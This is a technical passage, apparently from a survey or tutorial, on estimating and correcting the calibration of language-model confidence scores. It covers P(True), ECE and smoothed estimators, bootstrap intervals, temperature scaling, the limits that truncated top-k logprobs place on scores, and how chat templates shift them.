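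Wording also affects the result, because different phrasings of an answer compete for probability. To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "? the answer is:". A rare phrase such as "Whirlpool bath" has a low probability in both places, so the ratio measures how much the question raised that probability. The ratio can be used to choose an answer, but it can exceed 1, so it isn't the probability that the answer is right.

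The best rule depends on the dataset. These are the accuracies that Holtzman and colleagues report for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Dataset | Product | Length-corrected | Divided by neutral probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

Each rule performs best on one dataset, and the gaps are as large as 25 points, so a confidence score would depend heavily on which rule is used. Kadavath and colleagues also found that calibration was worse when models had to write out the whole option than when they only had to write its letter.

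Holtzman and colleagues obtained the GPT-3 probabilities through OpenAI's API in 2021. The chat endpoint that OpenAI now documents returns logprobs only for output tokens, so outsiders can use them to score only the model's own answer. *I-CALM* (2026) averages the logprobs of a free-text answer's tokens and exponentiates the result, which gives the length-corrected score. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) instead describes multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, without correcting for length, after the model has written its reasoning. Both scores still depend on how the answer is worded.

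### Asking whether an answer is true

The option-normalised score is relative, so a wrong option can score highly just because the others look worse. To test whether models could judge each answer on its own merits, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. They had more success with a method they call P(True), in which they ask the model about one answer at a time.

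The method takes two requests. In the first, the model answers the question, for example with "George Washington was the first president". In the second, the model sees the question and that answer, and chooses whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The confidence is the probability of (A). *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* instead uses the probability of the word "True". Both versions work through a closed API because the model only has to write a letter or a word, and the answer it judges can be any length. As before, the score can be raw or normalised, now with two options.

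If the model writes "False", the response may not include the probability of "True", but that probability can't be larger than one minus the probability of "False". For another of the Ada Lovelace questions in OpenAI's guide, the model writes "False" with a probability of 99.14%, so the probability of "True" is at most 0.86%.

Kadavath and colleagues first tried P(True) on answers taken from existing multiple-choice questions, pairing each right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. The largest model was well calibrated except at very high and very low probabilities, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder, and without worked examples P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. This may be because a model's own wrong answers are the ones it rates as plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller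 models.

Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgements on short-answer tasks, but helped less with code and long solutions to maths problems. These results are for models without preference fine-tuning, so they may not carry over to current chat models.

P(True) also works on multiple-choice questions, with a separate request for each option. The resulting probabilities need not add up to 1. A model might give two incompatible answers 0.80 each, so at least one of those probabilities must be too high. Dividing by the total would hide the inconsistency, so it is better to keep the original values and test their calibration directly. If a model tends to give the letter A extra probability whatever it stands for, a prompt that always makes (A) "True" will also inflate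 every score. Asking each question again with the labels swapped and averaging the two probabilities of "True" should cancel much of that bias.

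## Computing calibration error and correcting it

After scoring, each answer has a confidence $c_i$ and a mark $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The common calibration measures use only these values, but different measures can rank the same two models differently.

### From reliability diagram to ECE

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. To draw one, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compute two averages for each bin $B_m$:

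$$\text{acc}(B_m) = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} y_i, \qquad \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} c_i$$

A calibrated model's bins lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Bins below the diagonal show overconfidence and bins above it show underconfidence. ECE is the average distance from the diagonal over $M$ bins, weighted by each bin's share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

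Here is the calculation for 100 invented answers in three bins:

| Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.97 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.1020 |
| 25 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.0275 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.137, and about three quarters of that comes from the first bin. A reliability diagram wouldn't show this because, as Guo and colleagues point out, it doesn't display how many answers each bin holds. A histogram of the confidences under the diagram would show those counts.

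ECE also does not show the direction of the error. The first two bins are overconfident and contribute 0.1295 of the 0.137, while the third is underconfident and contributes 0.0075. Subtracting the underconfidence from the overconfidence gives 0.122, which is the average confidence (0.852) minus the overall accuracy (0.73). This signed difference is worth reporting next to the ECE.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds 30 answers with confidence 0.91, all correct, and 30 with confidence 0.99, of which 27 are correct. The two groups are off by 0.09 in opposite directions, so the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95 and its gap is zero.

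### Brier score, log loss and AUROC

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[\,y_i \ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\,\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC compares each of the $n_1$ right answers with each of the $n_0$ wrong ones:

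$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

A bracketed term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The next table gives all four measures for the 100 answers, assuming each answer's confidence equals its bin's mean confidence. The second row instead uses the overall accuracy as every answer's confidence, and the third uses the accuracy of the answer's bin.

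| Confidences | ECE | Brier | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.75, 0.55 (original) | 0.137 | 0.210 | 0.708 | 0.61 |
| 0.73 for every answer | 0 | 0.197 | 0.583 | 0.50 |
| 0.80, 0.64, 0.60 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.565 | 0.61 |

The second and third rows have the same ECE, although the second, like Model X in the first section, gives every answer the same confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense contrast ECE with the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Log loss is also proper. The first and third rows have the same AUROC because it depends only on the order of the confidences.

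A good Brier score doesn't guarantee good calibration. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) explains that the expected value of any proper score is the sum of a calibration error and the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. In the example, the Brier score of 0.210 consists of 0.021 of calibration error and 0.190 of remaining loss (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.99 is miscalibrated but has a Brier score of 0.05, while a calibrated model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 0.70 has a much worse score of 0.21.

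A few confident mistakes can also dominate log loss. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9999 adds 9.2 to the sum, about as much as 87 right answers at 0.90. A wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes the log loss infinite. The Brier score for any single answer is at most 1.

### Scoring one option or all of them

ECE as defined above uses only the probability of the option the model chose, which is how Guo and colleagues use it. Some researchers instead compare every option's probability with how often that option is right. *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022) distinguishes the two as top-label and marginal calibration.

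Suppose a model always gives its four options confidences of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and its first choice is right 80% of the time. If we score only the first choice, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.17. If the other three options split the remaining 20% of cases equally, each is right 6.7% of the time and has a gap of 0.057. Averaging the gaps over all four options gives 0.085, half the first figure, for the same model and answers.

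The four gaps add up to 0.34, and Berta and colleagues define the error over several classes as such a sum rather than an average. An average also depends on the number of options. If the same model spread its remaining 0.03 over nine options, the average gap would be only 0.034. Researchers therefore need to report which options they scored and whether they averaged or added the gaps. The chosen-option version is easier to interpret for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

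### Why small samples inflate ECE

In the first bin of the example, 48 of 60 answers are right. The standard error of that accuracy is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20 / 60}$, or about 0.05, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.70 to 0.90. The bin's gap of 0.17 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.27. The standard error is 0.10 in the second bin and 0.13 in the third, so the third bin's gap of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero.

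These random errors don't average out, because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap. Whether chance pushes a bin's accuracy up or down, a calibrated model's gap gets larger. If a perfectly calibrated model has $M$ equally full bins with accuracy near $a$, its expected ECE is approximately $0.8\sqrt{a(1-a)M/n}$. With $a = 0.75$, this gives:

| Labelled answers | Expected ECE with 5 bins | Expected ECE with 15 bins |
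|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.035 | 0.060 |
| 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The true calibration error is zero in every cell, so an ECE of 0.06 from 500 answers and 15 bins is no evidence of miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the bias can differ between models, so it doesn't necessarily cancel when researchers compare two of them. A model with accuracy near 75% has noisier bins than one near 97%, so chance inflates its ECE more. The same paper proposes estimating the bias by simulation and subtracting it, which helps most with many bins or few answers.

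Using fewer bins reduces this noise but allows more errors to cancel inside each bin. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that best balances the two problems. This number grows with the sample size. Bins can have equal width, each covering the same range of confidence, or equal mass, each holding the same number of answers. If most confidences are above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put most of the data into one bin. In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found consistently less bias with equal-mass bins.

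### Estimators without bins

Small changes in confidence can cause large changes in ECE when they move answers across a bin edge. A model that assigns 0.90 confidence to every answer and is right on 90% of them has an ECE of 0. If its confidence rose to 0.901 on the right answers and fell to 0.899 on the wrong ones, a bin edge at 0.90 would separate the two groups and the ECE would rise to 0.18.

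Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. At each confidence level $t$, they average the differences between outcome and confidence, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to $t$. The weights $K_\sigma$ follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, which they reflect at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. The error is then

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt.$$

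With smoothing, a tiny change in confidence causes only a small change in the measured error. The width of the smoothing curve still matters, because a wider curve never gives a larger error, but the method sets the width automatically, in proportion to the error it reports. In the paper's opening example, the binned ECE is 0.161 with 15 bins, and the smoothed ECE is 0.138 with an uncertainty of 0.016. The accompanying Python package, `relplot`, also draws the matching reliability diagram. The method is for yes-or-no outcomes, so it suits the chosen-option version of ECE.

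Published figures may still depend on settings. For example, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses `relplot` for its diagrams but fixes the smoothing width at 0.05. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that a different metric is also called smooth ECE, so a paper should cite the one it used.

Berta and colleagues use part of the data to fit a rule that corrects each confidence, then measure how much the rule reduces a suitable loss on the rest. No rule can reduce the expected loss by more than the true calibration error, so on average the result is a lower bound. Binned ECE tends to be too high, so the two estimates are useful together. If the lower bound is well above zero, the miscalibration is unlikely to be an artefact of binning.

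The choice of estimator often matters less than these problems suggest. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) found that binned ECE closely tracked a smoothed version on image classifiers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared token probabilities with verbalized confidence on five open language models and four datasets. Changing the estimator moved the ECE gap between the two measures by only 0.005 to 0.027 on average. Each test had at least 734 answers, though, and the differences could be larger in smaller samples.

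### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result depends on which questions happened to be in the test. The researcher draws $n$ questions at random from the $n$ in the dataset, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the squared version of ECE, *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead derives an interval from a normal distribution.

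Comparisons between two models or two confidence scores should use a paired bootstrap. Each draw uses the same questions for both and records the difference between their ECEs. Hard questions then affect both sides, which usually gives a narrower interval than treating the two as separate samples. Kim and Kang recommend calling one score better only when the interval for the difference excludes zero. They examined how often reading token probabilities after a different prompt changed which score had the higher AUROC. The raw figures showed a change in 13 of 20 cases, but the intervals supported only 8.

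That rule doesn't work for a single ECE, because an ECE can't be negative and even a perfectly calibrated model will normally have an interval above zero. A better check is to keep the confidences, simulate whether each answer is right using its confidence as the probability, compute the ECE, and repeat. For the 100-answer example, the simulated ECE would average about 0.04. Values near 0.137 would be very rare, because a calibrated model would get about 2 of the 60 answers in the first bin wrong, and this one got 12 wrong.

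### How many labelled answers are enough

In *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), the smallest difference in calibration error that a benchmark can detect between two models is approximately

$$\delta = \left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate, $n$ the number of questions, and $L$ a limit on how quickly the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. Wang gives these values for $L = 1$:

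| Benchmark | Questions | Assumed error rate | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 14,042 | 15% | 0.022 |
| MMLU, one subject | 250 | 15% | 0.084 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 40% | 0.079 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 1,319 | 8% | 0.039 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 50% | 0.136 |

Because of the cube root, halving the detectable difference takes eight times as many questions. Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit. For a fixed number of questions, the detectable difference shrinks as a model improves, but more slowly than the error rate. With 1,000 questions, it is 0.058 for a model that is wrong 20% of the time and 0.027 for one that is wrong 2% of the time, which is larger than the second model's entire error rate. Reducing the detectable difference to half the error rate would take 200 questions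 for the first model and 20,000 for the second.

These are rough figures from a preprint by a single independent researcher. The formula assumes that the gap changes smoothly with confidence, and it leaves out constant factors. It also covers the hard case, in which the gap can vary freely from one confidence level to another. Overall overconfidence is much easier to detect. If a model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly with an average confidence of 0.998, the difference of 0.018 is about four times the standard error of its accuracy. For accurate models, the number of wrong answers is a better measure of a test's strength than the number of questions. Wang shows that no method can detect miscalibration comparable to the error rate when the model is expected to make fewer than about one error on the test.

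### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects confidence with a single number, $T$. The researcher divides every option's logprob by $T$, exponentiates, and renormalises so that the options sum to 1:

$$p_T(o) = \frac{p(o)^{1/T}}{\sum_{o' \in O} p(o')^{1/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the confidence less extreme, as the temperature setting in a request does, but the researcher applies $T$ after the API has responded.

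Guo and colleagues define the method with logits, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that log-probabilities give exactly the same result, because renormalising the probabilities removes the constant that separates the two. The calculation needs a probability for every option, which a truncated list of token probabilities may not provide.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers that predate today's language models. One network's ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. Another's fell from 8.0% to 4.1% on a set of news articles. Wang argues that the lowest CIFAR-100 results are too small to measure reliably with that test set, but a fall of 15 points is far too large to be noise.

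#### Fitting T

The usual choice is the $T$ that minimises log loss on a set of labelled answers. This version of log loss uses the probability of the correct option, whether or not the model chose it:

$$\mathcal{L}(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_T(o_i^{\text{correct}})$$

Any standard optimiser can find the minimum quickly because the loss is convex in $1/T$, unless the model made no mistakes on the set. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, which would push every confidence to 100%. This is a risk when the model is accurate and the set of questions is small. They suggest requiring $T$ to be at least 1, so that scaling cannot make the model more confident.

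The answers used to fit $T$ must be separate from those used to measure the corrected ECE. Otherwise the corrected ECE partly reflects how well $T$ fits those particular answers. The third row of the earlier table is an extreme case, where setting each bin's confidence to its own accuracy gives an ECE of exactly 0 on those answers, regardless of the ECE on new ones. The effect is much smaller when $T$ is the only number being fitted, but separating the data takes little effort. A researcher with 1,000 questions could fit $T$ on 300 and report the ECE of the other 700 both before and after scaling. The first figure measures the calibration error of the confidence the API returns, and the second measures the error that remains after scaling.

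#### What scaling changes

Temperature scaling never changes which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. It can change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options. Consider two questions with these option probabilities:

| | Option probabilities | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
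| Question 2 | 0.65, 0.33, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Question 1 has higher confidence than Question 2 before scaling but lower confidence after it. Softening moves probability towards the weaker options, and three of Question 1's options gain substantially, while two of Question 2's started near zero. Because scaling can change the order of questions by confidence, it can also change AUROC, and anyone reporting AUROC should state whether the confidences were scaled. The order never changes when each question has only two options.

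A single $T$ also can't correct overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others. In the 100-answer example, a $T$ above 1 would bring the first bin's confidence of 0.97 closer to its accuracy of 0.80, but it would also lower the third bin's confidence of 0.55, which is already below its accuracy of 0.60. More flexible corrections need more data. Matrix scaling, which fits a separate weight for every pair of options, raised the ECE of the same CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 25.5%.

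Researchers should refit $T$ for each model and prompt. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted with one prompt did not carry over to another, even when the answers were identical.

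## What is lost when only the top tokens are returned

An API that returns only the $k$ most likely tokens at each position (top-k truncation) can leave out answer options that option-normalised confidence and temperature scaling need. The listed probabilities still limit how likely the missing options can be.

### Limits on an absent option

The probabilities of the unlisted tokens add up to the missing mass, which is one minus the sum of the listed probabilities. Because the list contains the most likely tokens, no unlisted token can be more likely than the least likely listed one. An unlisted token's probability is therefore between zero and either the missing mass or the lowest listed probability, whichever is smaller.

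Suppose a model answers a four-option question and the API returns five tokens:

| Token | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| "B" | 0.900 | B |
| "The" | 0.050 | No option |
| " B" | 0.020 | B |
| "A" | 0.015 | A |
| "Answer" | 0.005 | No option |

The five returned tokens total 0.99, so the missing mass is 0.01. Option B has 0.92, A has 0.015, and C and D are not among the five. If C and D have almost no probability, the option-normalised confidence in B is 0.92 / 0.935, or 0.984. If together they have all the missing mass, it is 0.92 / 0.945, or 0.974. Truncation therefore leaves an uncertainty of about one percentage point in the confidence in B.

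For the general case, let $r$ be the missing mass, $q$ the lowest listed probability and $m$ the number of absent tokens that would spell one of the other options. Together these tokens can have at most $u = \min(r, mq)$. With $L$ as the summed probability of the listed options,

$$\frac{p(o^*)}{L + u} \;\le\; c_{\text{norm}} \;\le\; \frac{p(o^*)}{L}.$$

The upper bound assumes that the list contains every spelling of the chosen option. If a spelling might be missing, the bound must include its largest possible probability in both the numerator and the denominator.

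The cap of $q$ applies to each token separately, so an option that can be written as more than one token can exceed it. If "D" and " D" are both unlisted, option D could have a probability as high as 0.01, twice the lowest listed probability. The cap also has to come from the top-k tokens. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) used software that returns the logprob of the sampled token even when it is outside the top k. Such a token can be less likely than many unlisted ones, so its probability is not a valid cap.

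Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*. If two full distributions fit the same list of normalised logprobs, the probabilities they give to any group of tokens differ by at most the missing mass.

Rounding would also change the bounds. If an API rounded logprobs to two decimals, a reported −0.02 could stand for any probability from 0.975 to 0.985, a range as wide as the missing mass in the example. When the top token's probability is close to 1, the lowest listed probability is often a safer upper limit on an unlisted token's probability than the result of subtracting the listed probabilities from 1.

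If a provider rescales the listed probabilities to sum to 1, the total probability of the unlisted tokens is unknown. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) then counts returned answers instead. Option-normalised confidence still has a lower bound, because rescaling doesn't change the ratios between tokens. In the example, the bound stays at 0.974 if C and D have one spelling each. It drops to 0.958 if " A" and both spellings of C and D could each be as likely as "Answer".

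Rescaling distorts estimates of the probability outside the list far more. Nie and colleagues examined 3,200 positions with a small model trained on school maths problems. With 20 normalised logprobs, the probability outside the list averaged 0.176. Without normalisation, that average could have been as high as 0.908, because each of some 150,000 absent tokens might have been as likely as the last one listed.

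### Temperature scaling widens the interval

A temperature $T$ above 1 raises small probabilities relative to large ones, so it magnifies the uncertainty about absent options. At $T = 2.5$, a probability of 0.005 becomes 0.12 before renormalisation, while B's 0.92 becomes 0.97. C, which was at most 1/184 as likely as B before scaling, can therefore be about an eighth as likely afterwards.

| $T$ | Lowest confidence in B | Highest confidence in B | Width |
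|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.010 |
| 1.3 | 0.927 | 0.960 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.784 | 0.887 | 0.103 |
| 2.5 | 0.694 | 0.838 | 0.145 |

At $T = 2.5$ the interval is 14 times as wide as before scaling. The most overconfident models need the largest $T$, and their top-token lists are also likely to be missing options, because these models give those options so little probability.

### Which measures survive

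Log loss is affected most. If D is the correct answer and has only one spelling, its raw log loss is at least $-\ln 0.005$, or 5.3. With two absent spellings, the minimum is 4.6. The loss has no maximum. It is 13.8 if D's probability is one in a million and 27.6 if it is one in a trillion. Ten such questions in a set of 1,000 would add 0.05 to the average loss if each had a loss of 5.3, and 0.28 if each had a loss of 27.6.

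The usual method of fitting $T$ minimises this loss, so the fitted value can depend on values that the API didn't return. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) instead chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions. ECE uses only the chosen option's confidence, so it can't become infinite when the correct option is missing from the returned tokens. But the scaled confidence still depends on the value assigned to each missing option.

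| Measure | What a truncated list determines |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Exact, if no absent option could overtake the leading listed one |
| Raw score of the chosen option | Exact, if the list has all its spellings |
| Option-normalised confidence | An interval, usually narrow when the options hold most of the probability |
| Brier score and ECE of the chosen option | Usually close, if the confidence intervals are narrow |
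| AUROC | Uncertain only for pairs of answers whose intervals overlap |
| Temperature-scaled confidence | An interval that can become wide at high $T$ |
| Log loss of the correct option | Only a minimum, if that option is absent |

The intervals for single answers give exact limits on the Brier score and AUROC. Both are worst when every right answer is at the bottom of its interval and every wrong answer is at the top, and best in the reverse case. This method doesn't work for ECE. Computing ECE once with all the lower bounds and once with all the upper bounds shows how sensitive it is, but the true value can fall outside those two results, for example when confidences cross a bin edge.

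Truncation can change AUROC even when the intervals are tiny. If the chosen letter is the only answer option among the returned tokens, treating the other options' probabilities as zero gives a confidence of exactly 1. A model might have 200 such answers with true confidences between 0.98 and 0.9999, and those small differences might separate right answers from wrong ones, but truncation ties all 200 at 1.

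### Filling in the gaps

Researchers usually set absent options to zero, give them the lowest listed value, or drop the question. They can also report the bounds. Here is what each choice does to the five-token example, with one spelling each for C and D:

| Treatment of C and D | Confidence in B at $T = 1$ | Confidence in B at $T = 2.5$ | Raw log loss if D is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0.984 | 0.84 | Infinite |
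| Lowest listed value | 0.974 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Drop the question | None | None | None |
| Report bounds | 0.974 to 0.984 | 0.69 to 0.84 | At least 5.3 |

Assigning zero probability to options missing from the returned tokens can only raise the confidence in the chosen option, so an overconfident model looks worse calibrated and an underconfident one looks better. Some researchers replace zero with a tiny number to keep log loss finite, but the result then depends on the number they choose.

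Giving each absent option the lowest listed probability normally lowers confidence, which makes an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. It can also assign more probability than remains. If a ten-option question had seven absent letters, giving each of them 0.005 would use 0.035 when the missing mass is only 0.01. The imputed values should therefore not add up to more than the missing mass. The lowest value also depends on the length of the list. The 20th token is usually much less likely than the fifth, so a model whose API returns 20 alternatives would get a different correction from one whose API returns five.

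Dropping questions whose returned tokens don't include every answer option is the riskiest choice, because those questions are not a random sample. An option is often missing because the model strongly prefers another, which happens more on easy questions. Suppose the API returns every option for 300 of 1,000 questions, and on these the model has an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 55%. On the other 700, its average confidence is 0.99 and its accuracy is 97%. If the two groups fall in separate bins, dropping the 700 questions raises the ECE from 0.044 to 0.10 and lowers accuracy from 84% to 55%. The bias could also go the other way, for example if options are missing mainly when the model is confused about the format.

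Dropping cases can also mean that each model is tested on a different set. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) excluded any persona for which a model gave no valid rating on at least one question, so the set of personas varied by model. It did so because replies failed, not because token lists were incomplete, but a calibration study that dropped questions with incomplete lists would have the same problem. Comparing two models only on questions where both have complete lists fixes the mismatch, but those questions are still unrepresentative.

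Another option is to put the unassigned probability in a separate category. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked models to turn phrases such as "very likely" into numbers from 0 to 100. For OpenAI models, they added up the probabilities of the numbers in the top 20 tokens and put the remaining probability in a separate bin. This avoids inventing values for the missing numbers, but the bin mixes those numbers with words that are not answers.

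For a calibration study, the best main check is whether the conclusion is the same at both bounds. If it is, the choice of method for handling the missing tokens doesn't matter. Callers could once use `logit_bias` to push missing tokens into the list, but *llm api probs* reports that OpenAI now returns logprobs from before it applies the bias.

Repeating a request sometimes helps with options near the cut-off. Logprobs usually vary between identical requests, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) confirm, so an option may make the list on one try and miss it on the next. Averaging only the tries in which the option appears would leave out its low values and overestimate its probability, so the tries in which it is missing need bounds too.

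### Coverage of the vocabulary and coverage of the options

Several studies have measured how much of the total probability the top tokens hold. Shapiro and colleagues, who use top-20 lists to detect false statements in model output, compared 12 models:

| Tokens listed | Share of total probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 88–98% |
| 10 | 93–99% |
| 20 | 95–99.7% |

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) reports even better coverage for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Across 180,000 generated tokens, the median missing mass was below 0.0001 with only ten tokens listed. Nie and colleagues' figure of 0.176 is much higher, but it is an average, which a minority of very uncertain positions can raise. It also comes from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

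These figures describe positions throughout a text, and a particular token may be missing from the list even when coverage is high. In one check, Shapiro and colleagues fed existing responses through a model and looked up each next token. The top 20 held 99.0% of the probability, but 2.07% of the tokens they looked up were outside the top 19.

The missing probability matters most when the model is unlikely to start its response with a letter. Suppose the five listed tokens are "The" at 0.90, "I" at 0.04, "B" at 0.03, "Answer" at 0.012 and "To" at 0.008. The list covers 99% of the probability, but the missing 1% is large compared with B's 3%. If it all belongs to A, C and D, the confidence in B, normalized over the four options, is 0.75. If none of it does, the confidence is 1. The missing probability can change the confidence by at most $u/(L+u)$, where $L$ is the total probability of the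 listed options and $u$ is the missing probability. A study should therefore report how many options each list contains as well as the missing probability.

Entropy, which measures how widely a distribution is spread, is also sensitive to the missing tokens. Moslonka and colleagues bound the missing entropy by spreading the missing mass evenly over the remaining tokens. In the original five-token example, the listed tokens contribute 0.59 bits. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the missing 1% could add as much as 0.24 bits, although it can barely change the confidence in B.

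### Tests on multiple-choice questions

The most direct test compares calibration with and without truncation. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, a personal post by Sneiderman (2026), describes running four models on rented or local hardware with software that could return about 99,000 logprobs per position. Sneiderman cut these lists to various lengths, from one token upwards, and recomputed the expected calibration error (ECE) each time. On four-option questions, the ECE was flat from five tokens onwards.

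*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* reports that truncation changed the ECE by at most 0.00006 in the four self-hosted conditions. The paper has matching figures and appears to be the finished version of one that Sneiderman's post lists as in preparation. It uses equivalence tests because an ordinary significance test can miss a difference when the sample is too small. An equivalence test supports a claim of agreement only if the data rule out a difference as large as a margin fixed in advance, which was 0.02 here. Sneiderman's post gives ECEs from 0.066 to 0.564 for 11 models, so the differences between models were far larger than the effect of truncation.

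The result makes sense for a prompt that strongly encourages a letter, since all four letters can fit in a list of five tokens. Sneiderman found about 100 times as much missing probability mass in open-ended text as in multiple-choice answers at every list length. In the 140 open-ended completions, about one token in five lost more than 1% of its probability mass when 20 tokens were listed.

Costa and colleagues tested how imputing missing token probabilities affected results for five closed OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 Nano. The models played 100 personas and rated moral questions from 0 to 5. When a digit was absent from the top 20 tokens, the researchers gave it the lowest listed logprob, then repeated the analysis with a probability of effectively zero. They compared the resulting robustness scores, which are higher when a persona's ratings vary less, and susceptibility scores,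 which measure how far average ratings differ between personas. Even for the most affected model, robustness changed by less than 0.004 and susceptibility by less than 0.00004.

This is good evidence that the two repairs agree for averages over thousands of prompts. But the questions had no right answers, so the check doesn't cover ECE or the log loss of a correct option. The researchers also varied the temperature only between 0.3 and 1.3, and the interval in the five-token example is still fairly narrow at 1.3.

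The top tokens are less likely to include every option letter when a question has ten options. Karmakar and Chatterjee found all the option letters among the top 200 tokens for only 78.6% of MMLU-Pro questions, and closed APIs return at most the top 20.

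## How the prompt and chat format change the score

A model computes a letter's probability from all the text before it, including text that the caller didn't write. The same question can therefore produce different confidence scores depending on the instruction, the chat template and the first words of the reply.

### What comes before the letter

| Text before the scored token | Example | Who decides in a closed chat API |
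|---|---|---|
| System message | "You are a helpful assistant." | The caller, though the provider may add text |
| Role markers | The marker that opens the user's turn | The provider |
| Question, options and instruction | "Answer with the letter only." | The caller |
| Opening words of the reply | "The correct option is:" | Usually the model |
| Space before the letter | "B" or " B" | The model |

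Chat templates can add a lot of text without the user noticing. In Kim and Kang's tests of open models, the Qwen2.5 template added a system message naming the model and its developer, and the Ministral-3 template added a long system message with an unfilled placeholder for the date. With reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B's replies opened with an empty reasoning block.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open instruction-tuned models on MMLU with and without their chat templates. The template raised the ECE of all six, by 0.027 on average and 0.049 at most. The instruction before the question also differed slightly between the two prompts, so the template may not explain all of the increase. With P(True) as the confidence measure, the template raised the ECE of three models and lowered it for the other three.

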